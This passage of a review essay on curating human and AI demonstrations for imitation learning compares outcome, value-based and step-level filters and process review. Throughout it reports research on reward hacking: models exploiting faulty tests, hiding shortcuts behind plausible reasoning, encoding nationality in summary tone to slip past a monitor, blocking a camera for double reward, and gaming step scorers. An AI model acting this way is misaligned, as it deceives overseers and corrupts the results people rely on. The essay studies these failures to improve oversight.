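Another part of SCIZOR removes near-duplicates, meaning stretches that look alike and contain similar actions. This makes rare behaviour, good or bad, a larger share of the data.

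*Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Ghattas and Begum, 2025) scores parts of a task by how far they are from the typical way of doing them, allowing for normal variation, and treats the most distant parts as bad. This keeps the useful parts of failed episodes. But this kind of score may also penalize recoveries, which are unusual because most attempts don't need one.

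### Scoring steps by what usually follows

Value-based filters come from reinforcement learning on recorded data. They estimate Q(s,a), the total score that usually follows action a in situation s, and keep the actions with high estimates. Critic-regularized regression, introduced in 2020, compares this estimate with the average for the situation. Some versions give better actions more weight, and others remove those below the average. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* uses a quantile instead of the average, and a quantile of 0.9 keeps roughly the best tenth of the data.

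Q is an average over many episodes, so one lucky ending isn't enough for a bad action to pass the filter, and a good reply can pass even if the ticket failed. But when the only score is the final result, Q is the chance of getting that result.

Suppose 90% of agents respond to a locked-out customer with a question, which leads to a closed ticket 70% of the time. The other 10% exploit the success measure by closing the ticket immediately, which always counts as a success. Out of every 100 tickets, an outcome filter keeps 63 of the questions and all 10 immediate closures, so the share of immediate closures rises from 10% to 14%. A value-based filter that keeps only above-average actions rejects every question, because the average chance of closure is 73%. It keeps only the immediate closures, and the policy learns to always close the ticket immediately. Although this filter selects individual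 steps, it still selects them by the final result, and does so more strictly than an outcome filter.

### When steps from different people meet

A policy trained on approved steps can combine the work of people who never worked together. Suppose Mina finds the cause of a problem 90% of the time and then fixes it 60% of the time, while Tom finds the cause 60% of the time and then fixes it 90% of the time. Each solves 54% of their tickets. If a reviewer approves Mina's diagnoses and Tom's fixes, the policy could solve 81%.

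This figure assumes that Tom's fixes work as well after Mina's diagnoses as they do after his own. The records don't show whether this is true, because Mina and Tom never worked on the same ticket.

The assumption can fail badly. Suppose Mina and Tom each handle half the requests to delete old mailboxes, and 4% of customers have chosen the wrong mailbox. Mina makes a backup and then deletes the mailbox without asking. Tom makes no backup, but he asks the customer to confirm first. Neither of them loses a message, because Mina can restore the mailbox and Tom learns of the error before he deletes anything.

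A reviewer could reasonably approve everything the human demonstrators do. But if the policy can't see whether a backup exists, it will make a backup half the time and, independently, ask for confirmation half the time. A quarter of requests then have neither protection, and the policy loses messages on 1% of all requests. The demonstrators never lost any, so a limit set at a multiple of the human rate would still be zero.

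*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* lists as a safety benefit that the method encourages only actions already in the data. In this example every action is in the data, and a value-based filter makes the problem worse. Suppose the score subtracts the time taken and a large penalty for lost messages. A backup takes 10 minutes and a confirmation takes 20. The records contain no lost messages, so the penalty never applies. At the second step, deleting without asking is faster. That step takes 10 minutes on average across both people, so the estimated time for the whole job is 20 minutes with a backup and 10 without. The filter keeps the faster action at each step, so the policy skips both the backup and the confirmation and loses messages on 4% of requests. The paper's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the situation includes everything relevant to what happens next.

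Showing the policy the full history of the episode mostly solves the problem, because in the records only Mina deletes without asking, and she always has a backup. But a filter can bring the problem back. If a reviewer rejects Tom's question as a waste of the customer's time, the policy has no approved example of what to do without a backup, and the most similar approved step is Mina's deletion of the mailbox.

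### Waiting, checking and asking

Tom's question looks wasteful only because its benefit comes later and on few requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in SCIZOR, which assumes that tasks progress steadily. Their examples are stirring food repeatedly and waiting for it to cook. Two seconds of standing by the stove score close to 2 whether the cook is waiting for the sauce or has forgotten the next step.

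Developers can have good reasons to remove pauses. In *MoMaGen* (2025), people steering a simulated robot found depth hard to judge and often hesitated before grasping an object. *MoMaGen* removed stretches in which the robot's joints had barely moved over five time steps, because such stretches can harm policies with little memory. One of its policies used only two steps of history and another used none.

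Suppose an operator holds still for 19 steps and closes the gripper on the 20th. The camera shows the same picture each time, so a policy without memory learns to hold still 95% of the time. If it always chooses the most likely action, it will never close the gripper. Removing the pause fixes this. But when waiting serves a purpose, such as letting a liquid settle, the developer should keep the pause and give the policy enough memory to track how long it has waited.

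Checks are just as easy to misjudge. Han and colleagues found that over 90% of the revisions AI models made during long reasoning didn't change whether the answer was right. But a check that rarely finds anything can still be worthwhile. If a one-minute check finds a mistake one time in 50, and each mistake found saves two hours, the check saves 2.4 minutes on average.

If people make this check half the time, and a reviewer approves only the checks that found a mistake, the policy will check only 2% of the time. The reviewer should instead judge each check by what the worker knew beforehand. If its score includes the two hours saved, a value-based filter handles this better because it averages over all the checks.

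A filter can include some exceptions. Tao and colleagues do not mask errors that come from reproducing a bug or running tests, because a programmer who runs a test may want to see it fail. Someone who knows the work has to write these exceptions. If they miss one, the effect can build up over a long episode, as in the example of the worker who never pauses.

### Correcting the data instead

Removing steps can't help much if nearly everyone handles a situation badly. The developer then needs better examples. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested a way of getting them from the model being trained.

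They split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each. Each model then answers the prompts from the other half, because on its own half it might repeat mistakes it memorised. Annotators compare every new answer with the original, and if they prefer the new answer, it replaces the original. Most of the experiments limit replacements to 15% of the dataset per round. The researchers then train a fresh model on the updated data and repeat the process.

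The tests used four settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Small language models stood in for unreliable people and supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. Models trained on these demonstrations did better than the small models that wrote them, so their answers could improve the data. Refining the data raised performance further in all four settings. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that uses the comparisons to adjust the model itself, brought little or no gain.

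The researchers also tested this with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. Refining the data worked better here too. One worker had described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a kind of natural forest, and the process replaced this with a correct explanation. However, the workers were rushed, and people who lack the skill for a task may make different mistakes. An AI model also judged the final results.

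The comparisons were essential, because performance fell when the researchers replaced answers without them. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt write that the data will improve as long as annotators choose the better answer more than half the time. But whether the data improves also depends on the quality of the new answers. Suppose that in 100 pairs of old and new answers, only the new answer is right in 10 pairs and only the old one is right in 20. If annotators choose correctly in 60% of each group, the dataset gains 6 right answers and loses 8.

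The method replaces whole answers, which is simpler than replacing a step in the middle of an episode because nothing in the record follows an answer. In a support conversation, by contrast, the customer might have responded differently to a corrected reply, and the rest of the transcript would no longer fit.

Correction can also take the data further from human behaviour than removal does. After six rounds at 15%, models could have written up to 90% of the answers. The quantilizer's limit doesn't apply to the model-written answers, because they may include some that no person would have given. The main evidence that they are safe is the judgement of the annotators who preferred them.

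## Does judging each step avoid rewarding exploits?

Process review seems likely to guard against exploits, because a reviewer who reads the transcript can see when an agent closed a ticket without solving the problem. An outcome filter would count that ticket as a success.

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case for judging each step in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Their organisation, Ought, was building an AI research assistant and wanted to train it on good reasoning instead of good results. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, even though they hadn't seen similar telescopes succeed. People can judge work this way even when the results will take decades to arrive. Judging the process also leaves a system with no outcome measure to game.

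For a filter on recorded work, the argument holds only if four things are true. Exploits must be visible in individual steps, and reviewers must recognise them there. Reviewers must also judge each step without being influenced by the final result. Finally, an episode must deserve approval whenever each of its steps does.

### How often do right answers rest on wrong steps?

An outcome filter is not enough, because bad work sometimes produces good results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of language models at DeepMind. One model imitated solutions written by people. Another generated its own solutions, imitated those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process, which amounts to several rounds of outcome filtering.

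The two models had similar rates of wrong final answers, 22.3% for the imitator of people and 23.5% for the filtered model. But among solutions with correct final answers, 11.4% of the imitator's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the filtered model's. These estimates are rough, and the 19.8% could be anywhere from 8% to 32%, depending on whether both raters had to see the mistake or only one. In one solution, the filtered model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the right number of masks.

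Uesato and colleagues expected the problem to be worse outside mathematics, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step may produce a good score, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two automatic scorers, one trained on final results and the other on ratings of each step. For each problem, each scorer picked the solution it rated highest from many. The one trained on steps picked a correct solution more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

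Newer models still reach right answers through wrong steps, but the mistakes are often harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. The other errors were mostly incorrect side remarks, slips that couldn't change the result, or mistakes that the model later corrected. A reviewer who rejected every solution with an error would discard 22 usable solutions to remove two bad ones.

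The rate can be much higher on problems where models tend to take shortcuts. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. On these questions, 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini came from flawed reasoning.

People also reach right answers by wrong reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) analysed 20,964 explanations that students gave for their answers on a mathematics platform. In 343 cases, a little under 3% of the correct answers, the reasoning was wrong. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of these cases. One of the two asked for (−8) − (−5). Some students subtracted 5 from 8 and added a minus sign because the question contained negatives. This method gives the right answer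 here but the wrong one for (−5) − (−8).

The students weren't trying to cheat, but the finding is useful for anyone looking for exploits. A developer can identify the tasks where a bad method can produce a good score and have reviewers check those first. At a support desk, these might be tickets that close automatically when a customer stops replying.

### Can reviewers find the bad step?

Imran and Bulathwela also tested AI reviewers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 84% of the students who were right for the wrong reasons and wrongly flagged 6% of those whose reasoning was sound. Because sound reasoning was much more common, it raised about four false alarms for every correct flag. The researchers concluded that such a reviewer can't screen students on its own.

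False alarms do less harm in a filter than in a teacher, since each one only removes a training example. Out of 1,000 correct answers in these data, about 27 rest on flawed reasoning. A review of this quality would leave about 4 of those and 915 of the sound answers, reducing the flawed share from 2.7% to 0.5%. Losing sound answers matters more if the false alarms fall mostly on unusual but valid methods.

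Finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong is much harder than noticing that it contains an error. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators worked separately on the same solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. The eight AI reviewers in the main study, which weren't given the correct answer, identified the right step in an average of 26% of the flawed solutions.

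A developer who masks single steps will therefore often mask the wrong one. Rejecting the whole episode only requires a reviewer to judge whether it contains a serious fault, which is easier than locating the fault, but it discards more good work. Masking a few steps on either side of the chosen step is a compromise. In the pilot, agreement rose to 64% when annotators' choices were counted as matching if they were within one step of each other.

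Reviewers can also lack the context to recognise good steps. Suppose a billing fault last month locked the accounts of customers with invoices from a certain week. An agent who learned this from a colleague asks a customer for the date of an old invoice. The transcript doesn't mention the fault, so the question looks pointless to a reviewer who doesn't know about it. To judge the question properly, the reviewer would have to repeat much of the agent's investigation. A quick review therefore favours steps whose purpose is obvious to an outsider.

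### Exploits that leave no trace

Some exploits don't appear in the record. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit exploits by language models that write out their reasoning. An exploit is explicit if it shows in the model's output, and implicit if the model hides it behind plausible but fabricated reasoning.

Mang and colleagues found signs of such hidden shortcuts. Their small model sometimes wrote several confused steps and then jumped to the correct result, which they call a "miracle step". To test whether the model needed the reasoning, they made it answer immediately and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. They think the model had probably memorised some answers during its earlier training.

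A person can do the same by copying a solution from a phone that the recording software doesn't capture. The recorded keystrokes would show someone typing a correct program with unusual confidence. Most recordings of human work contain actions without the thoughts behind them, so a reviewer has less evidence than when judging a model that writes out its reasoning.

Even visible reasoning may give an incomplete picture. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Models began to reason about what the tests missed before they often exploited those gaps, and direct questions revealed more of this ability than their written reasoning did. When the researchers switched to a correct score, visible exploits became rare, but the model could still identify them when asked. Exploiting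 returned quickly after they restored the flawed score. A reviewer who saw only the work done under the correct score would have found little to reject.

### When honest answers teach cheating

Another experiment shows that an outcome filter can fail even when it makes no mistakes. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with a set of visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case specially. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding a special case, and the model exploited the tests 28% of the time.

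The researchers then built a training set without exploits by sampling ten answers to each problem, selecting honest ones and removing any remaining exploits. They trained the model on these answers but left out the instruction that had encouraged exploits. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model exploited the tests more often than it had before training. When the researchers used the same prompt to generate the answers and to train on them, the rate fell. Training on honest answers with the changed prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on exploits alone.

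The reasoning before the answers may explain this. Half of the reasoning traces in the training set mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one trace, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests and then wrote a correct program. Without the original instruction in the prompt, the model learned to think about the tests without being asked.

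Subliminal learning may also have contributed, because the model trained on its own outputs. To check this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. All of them exploited the tests more than they did after standard training, though the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. So hidden traits specific to one model can't explain the whole increase.

The filter may also have changed the mix of problems. If it removes every exploit, the remaining problems may be the ones that are hard to exploit, and a model that thinks about exploiting them but doesn't may still exploit easier ones. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this effect, because even a problem the model usually exploits is likely to get at least one honest answer.

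The researchers tested only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't believe this mechanism explains why leading models exploit their tests today. Still, the result shows that training examples that pass a filter on final answers can transmit a tendency to cheat, even when none of them contains an act of cheating. It is unknown whether reviewing the reasoning would have prevented this, because the researchers had not tested a training set without the suspicious traces.

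Human recordings differ from this experiment in two important ways, since they seldom include the demonstrators' reasoning and people share no weights with the model. The nearest parallel is a support desk that paid bonuses for closures while it made the recordings. The bonus doesn't appear in the recordings, so a policy trained on them might learn to hurry customers towards closure as the normal way of working, even if a perfect filter had removed every false closure. This risk is plausible, but the experiment provides no direct evidence for it.

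### Reviewers who know how it ended

Knowing the result makes it harder to judge the work. Psychologists call the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out *outcome bias*. The same guess at a fix can make an agent look decisive if it works and careless if it doesn't.

AI reviewers show a similar tendency. When Yeadon and colleagues told their eight reviewers the correct final answer, the reviewers caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. Knowing the answer did not measurably help them catch solutions that had the right answer but contained a wrong step, even though the prompt had warned them that faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer.

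The researchers then gave seven of the reviewers solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were correct. The reviewers flagged these solutions 66 points less often than when they knew the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a reviewer had previously found the exact error without knowing any answer, but it now passed the solution in 98 of them.

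Reviewers also flagged sound solutions 58 points more often when they were given a false answer as the correct one. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which an AI evaluator noticed that a solution's steps were out of order but found an excuse for this and awarded full marks.

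Hiding the result is the obvious remedy, but it also removes useful information. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to label steps in mathematical solutions, trained scorers on the labels, and rated the scorers from 0 to 100 on how well they found errors.

| How the labelling model worked | Resulting scorer |
|---|---|
| One review, without the answer | 63.9 |
| One review, with the answer | 66.4 |
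| Majority of 16 reviews for each step, without the answer | 67.5 |

Hiding the answer worked worse than showing it when there was only one review. It worked slightly better when each step was decided by a vote across 16 reviews, which takes far more resources.

Hiding everything that comes after a step can also make the judgement harder. When Yeadon and colleagues showed their reviewers the physics solutions one step at a time, balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614. This measure gives equal weight to catching flawed solutions and passing sound ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The drop may not be due entirely to hiding the later steps, because judging every step separately also creates more chances for a false alarm.

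A developer could ask reviewers for one judgement before revealing the result and another afterwards. In the physics study, this led reviewers to catch 94% of the wrong answers they had first passed, but only 18% of the flawed solutions with right answers. It also led them to withdraw some correct objections. The developer could prevent such withdrawals by letting reviewers add objections after seeing the result but not remove any, though this would also keep false alarms that the result could have cleared up.

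### When every step looks acceptable

An exploit can also consist entirely of acceptable steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define a multi-step exploit as one in which at least two steps are necessary and none is sufficient alone. In their first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned points for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the difficult cases, and then for code that passed those tests.

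With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. This method gives each action credit for the points that follow it, so the trivial tests earned credit for making the coding step easy.

The researchers' alternative, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), removes that credit. It trains each action to maximise

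immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, without seeing what actually happens. Both methods used the same scores for the individual steps. The MONA model earned fewer points during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loans from its summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised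 this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The third experiment used a small simulated world in which an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. The agent learned to do this when training accounted for enough future steps, but not when it accounted for only the next one.

Exploits came back when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed model finish each episode and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The model being trained again learned to encode nationality. Many step labels have the same weakness. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that they come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. Labels from sampled continuations depend on results, as the value-based filters in the previous section do.

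These experiments involve reinforcement learning, but the distinction also applies to filters. Suppose 10% of programmers write trivial tests and always pass them, while the other 90% write thorough tests and pass half the time. For every 100 recordings, an outcome filter keeps 10 episodes with trivial tests and 45 with thorough ones, so the share with trivial tests rises from 10% to 18%. A reviewer who judges each step and sees nothing wrong with either kind of test misses the exploit but doesn't reward it, because the share stays at 10%.

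This is the strongest point in favour of process review, and it requires less of reviewers than the original argument did, because they don't have to recognise the exploit as long as they don't prefer it to honest work. But a policy can still combine approved steps in ways that no demonstrator did, as with the skipped backup and the skipped confirmation in the mailbox example.

MONA can't prevent an exploit that fits into one step, such as code that lists the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step as large as an overseer can judge accurately. For a support desk, that might mean reviewing a whole diagnosis instead of each reply.

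MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers' example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, because those systems' exploits were still easy enough to detect and correct.

### Approval is also a score

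A reviewer's approval is also a proxy, and its errors won't be random. Suppose 8% of episodes contain a crude exploit that the reviewer catches 95% of the time, and another 2% contain a subtle one that the reviewer catches 20% of the time. The reviewer also approves 94% of honest episodes. Keeping only the approved episodes cuts exploits from 10% of the data to 2.3%. But subtle exploits make up four-fifths of those that remain, and their share of the data barely falls, from 2% to 1.8%.

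The problem gets worse when a system trains to maximise approval. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics with automatic step scorers as the only source of reward. The model's scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of its answers were correct. About 43% of the gain in score came from changes in style.

One of the two scorers the researchers studied rewarded elaborate but faulty reasoning. The other rewarded short text that avoided mistakes by having very little content. This second scorer also tended to give a solution the same high score when the researchers attached it to an unrelated question.

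The way a developer combines step scores can create another loophole. If the overall score is the share of correct steps, a solution with two correct steps and two wrong ones scores 50%. Adding 16 trivial but correct steps raises that to 90% without fixing anything. Using the lowest step score instead prevents this, but it can favour solutions that attempt as little as possible.

Step scores can still be useful for training. Rahman and colleagues trained a model using the final verdict of a scorer that first explained its judgement of each step. The model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward depended on the correct answer. Mang and colleagues trained a model using a separate marking guide for each problem. It solved 62.6% of the problems in a competition with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% when the reward was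 for the answer alone. Miracle steps became 71% less common.

Another approach uses the result and the step scores together. Ye, Yu and colleagues, in *Beyond Correctness*, introduced PROF, a filter for reinforcement learning that keeps correct answers with high average step scores and incorrect answers with low ones. The incorrect answers serve as examples of what to avoid. PROF improved final accuracy by over 4% compared with blending the two scores into a single reward, and the reasoning steps also got better. The step scores only choose among answers whose correctness is already known, so an impressive style can't make up for a wrong answer.

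That safeguard works when the check on the result is reliable. If exploits always pass it, adding the check can make the data worse than using approval alone. If a reviewer approves all honest work and one exploit in six, approval alone divides the odds of an exploit by six. If honest work succeeds half the time, also requiring a good result discards half of it and doubles those odds, so the combined filter divides them by only three. The check also removes honest failures, which may justify a higher share of exploits if the exploits are rare and mild.

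### Old recordings and new ones

A fixed archive has an advantage over continuing collection because people can't change their past behaviour to please a new reviewer. The filter can only select from existing episodes so, as before, keeping half of them can at most double an exploit's share.

This protection is weaker if the new reviewer reuses a checklist that supervisors graded calls with, because the filter will then favour the agents who had best learned to satisfy the checklist. It is safer to use criteria that did not affect anyone's pay or promotion at the time.

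As collection continues, demonstrators can adapt to the review. In the example with crude and subtle exploits, suppose they earn money for approved episodes, and everyone who used the crude exploit switches to the subtle one. The reviewer is as strict as before but now catches only 20% of all exploits, so exploits make up 8.6% of the kept data, almost as much as the original 10%.

The trained system can adapt too, if the developer retrains it on its own approved work. Suppose a reviewer approves every episode with a certain exploit but only 94% of honest episodes. One round of filtering multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1/0.94, or about 1.06, which is hard to notice. After 11 rounds the odds have roughly doubled. A developer can look for this drift by having different reviewers examine a random sample from each round, including episodes that the usual reviewer rejected, without using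 their judgements for pay or training.

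## Which filter produced better policies when they were compared directly?

Step filters produced better policies in some direct comparisons, and episode filters did in others. Most of the tests use robots, because a robot can repeat a task hundreds of times and its success rate is easy to measure. The results need careful reading because researchers often change both the unit they filter and the evidence they use to judge it.

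### Steps against episodes

Many of these studies use RoboMimic, a set of recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm. Its multi-operator data come from six people, and its creators rated two of them "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Each task has 300 recordings, 100 from each pair. In the Can task the arm moves a drinks can between bins, and in the harder Square task it fits a square nut over a peg. Every recording ends in success, so an outcome filter would keep them all.

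Zhang and colleagues compared SCIZOR, their step filter based on task progress, with an episode filter called DemInf. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, had introduced DemInf to score recordings by *mutual information*, which measures how much a situation reveals about the action:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

Here H(A) is the variety of actions in the whole dataset and H(A|S) is the variety that remains once the situation is known. An episode scores well if it adds to the overall variety and each of its actions is predictable from the situation.

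DemInf calculates a score for every step, then averages the scores over each episode. Hejna and colleagues decided against filtering single steps because the scores are lowest around when the gripper closes. The timing of that action is hard to predict, but a robot can't pick anything up without learning to close its gripper.

Zhang and colleagues also used Sirius-Fleet, a set of 1,500 recordings from a real robot. The robot worked by itself until a model predicted trouble, and then a person took over, so one episode could contain both good and bad work. The table gives average success rates after each method removed the same share of the data.

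| What the filter removed | RoboMimic | Sirius-Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | 55% | 45% |
| Low-scoring episodes (DemInf) | 65% | about 60% |
| Steps with little progress | 61% | 64% |
| Near-duplicates | 48% | 63% |
| Steps with little progress and near-duplicates (full SCIZOR) | 62% | 80% |

On RoboMimic, SCIZOR did slightly worse than DemInf, even though the researchers had used RoboMimic to help choose SCIZOR's thresholds. They attribute the lower score to the data's clear division into three levels of skill. On Sirius-Fleet, SCIZOR beat DemInf by 19.2 points according to the paper's text, or about 20 according to its results for each task, while removing only 7.9% of the data.

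But most of that lead depends on removing near-duplicates, which has little to do with mistakes. Removing only the steps with little progress beat DemInf by about four points. With at most 30 trials per task, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

SCIZOR was also compared with Re-Mix, which weights each dataset in a large collection as a whole. This is coarser than filtering by person, since one dataset can contain many people's demonstrations. SCIZOR's success rate averaged about 31% over two simulated tasks, 3.5 percentage points higher than Re-Mix's. Each figure for SCIZOR comes from only two training runs, so this lead is uncertain too.

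Mixing the episode's mean score into each step's score raised SCIZOR's average success over four tasks from 37.9% to 43.2%. Zhang and colleagues reason that a clumsy operator's other actions are probably worse than they look.

Episode filtering can also fail. In Hejna and colleagues' tests, DemInf raised success on the Can task by more than 10 points over training on everything. But when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all the recordings worked slightly better than training on the half DemInf selected. Half of the 60 recordings contained deliberate mistakes, but these seem to have been useful anyway, perhaps because the task was hard and the dataset was small.

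### Choosing episodes by how the robot performs

A person may succeed with a technique that a robot can't copy reliably. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, therefore let the robot's own attempts decide which human recordings to keep. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the recordings.
2. Run it at several points during training, and note which attempts succeed.
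3. Train a small classifier to predict from a single situation whether the attempt will succeed.
4. Average the classifier's predictions over each human episode, and discard episodes below a threshold.

In a simulated peg task, the filter raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4% over six mixtures of human and scripted recordings. On four real tasks with human recordings, the gains ranged from 15 to 40 percentage points. When the robot had to pick a strawberry from a crowded plate, the filter tended to discard recordings in which the person reached from above. The people had succeeded that way, but the robot often failed when it copied them.

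The study also includes the fairest comparison of units, because it used the same classifier to judge whole episodes and shorter chunks. Filtering by episode gave 94.4% and filtering by chunk 93.4%, although chunks did better in two of the six mixtures. The recordings differed mainly in technique, such as where the gripper held the nut. A technique usually lasts for the whole episode, so judging each chunk separately added little information.

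Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimated how each recording had affected the robot's success. They ran the trained policy and gave each attempt a result R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. Then they estimated how much each recorded human step had raised the probability of each action the robot took. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of a recording is

average over attempts of (R × total influence on the robot's actions).

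Suppose a recording has an influence of 0.2 and 0.1 on two successful attempts and 0.6 on a failed one. Its score is (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.6)/3 = −0.1, so it would be among the first removed. The method uses a mathematical approximation of what would happen if the recording had slightly more weight, because retraining the policy without each recording would take far too long.

One of the real tasks was to tuck a box under a shelf. In two-thirds of the recordings, the demonstrators slid the box into place, and in the rest they lifted it first. The researchers then changed the box's weight distribution so that sliding failed. A policy trained on all the recordings always slid the box, so it never succeeded. A policy trained on data filtered with CUPID succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. Demo-SCORE could not help because it needs some successes to learn from. DemInf favoured the sliding recordings, which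 were smoother and more predictable.

In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sometimes with a second book lying on top. The policy often failed when there was a second book, because it had learned to rely on the colour of the background. Demo-SCORE's classifier appeared to attribute these failures to the second book instead. A filter on results that makes this mistake discards the recordings that show how to handle the difficult case, much as a filter on raw records would exclude an agent who takes the hardest tickets. CUPID raised success on this task from 44% to 84%.

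Even with CUPID, filtering could lower success. On RoboMimic's Square task, removing almost any of the recordings did so, but on the simplest task, lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough. The researchers also tried removing recordings by skill rating, worst first. RoboMimic assigns these ratings to operators, so this is close to filtering by person. Removing the lowest-rated recordings lowered success on two of the three tasks, even though it raised the average rating of the remaining data.

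### A later test of ways to rank episodes

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) got a very different result for CUPID in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*. They compared four ways of removing half the episodes, on RoboMimic and on recordings by the 15 lay users from Sojib and Begum's earlier work. The averages below cover the Can and Square tasks, each with two kinds of policy input.

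| How they chose which half to remove | RoboMimic | Lay users |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 91% | 25% |
| Skill ratings | 93% | 50% |
| DemInf | 94% | 48% |
| CUPID | 88% | 19% |
| Spectral power (their own method) | 94% | 55% |

On RoboMimic, filtering had little room to help because the unfiltered policy already succeeded 91% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simpler policy did much worse on the same tasks. With the lay users' recordings, three of the filters roughly doubled the success rate, but CUPID lowered it. One possible reason is that the unfiltered policies seldom succeeded, which left CUPID few successes to learn from. Removing half the data may also have been too much. The comparison of success rates didn't test removing data at random, so it can't show whether the harm came from removing the wrong data or from having less of it.

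The winning method treats the path of the robot's hand as a signal, splits it into slow and fast vibrations, and adds up their power. Sojib and colleagues interpret a high total as a sign of jerky movement. As printed, however, the formula can't detect jerkiness. By a standard result called Parseval's theorem, the total over all frequencies depends only on the number of time steps and the positions visited:

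total power = T × Σ (distance from the origin)²,

where T is the number of time steps. Visiting the same positions in a jerky order would give the same total. The measure may work mainly because clumsy recordings take longer. It is at least cheap, taking about 10 seconds per dataset compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID.

A smaller test with five older adults isolates differences between episodes by the same person. Each participant supplied 15 to 20 recordings of a robot opening a microwave. The researchers adapted a separate copy of a pretrained policy to each person's data, so filtering by person was not possible within a dataset. Removing 40% of each person's episodes raised average success from 15% to 38% with the spectral method and to 27% with DemInf. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the results for individuals are rough. For one participant, DemInf cut success from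 35% to 15%.

The method a paper proposes usually comes out ahead in that paper's comparisons. The papers also use different policies and remove different amounts of data, so the methods can't be reliably ranked overall.

### Masking mistakes in AI-written episodes

The available comparisons for software agents used demonstrations from AI models, not people. Tao and colleagues trained smaller models on bug fixes recorded from Qwen3-Coder-480B and masked the steps that had caused errors. They measured the share of problems the models solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

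| Model and training order | No masking | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, mixed order | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, easy episodes first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, mixed order | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 32 billion parameters, easy episodes first | 50.4% | 52.6% |

Masking added 2.0 to 3.0 points in every case. All of these models trained on episodes that had already passed a filter, so this gain is in addition to any gain from episode selection.

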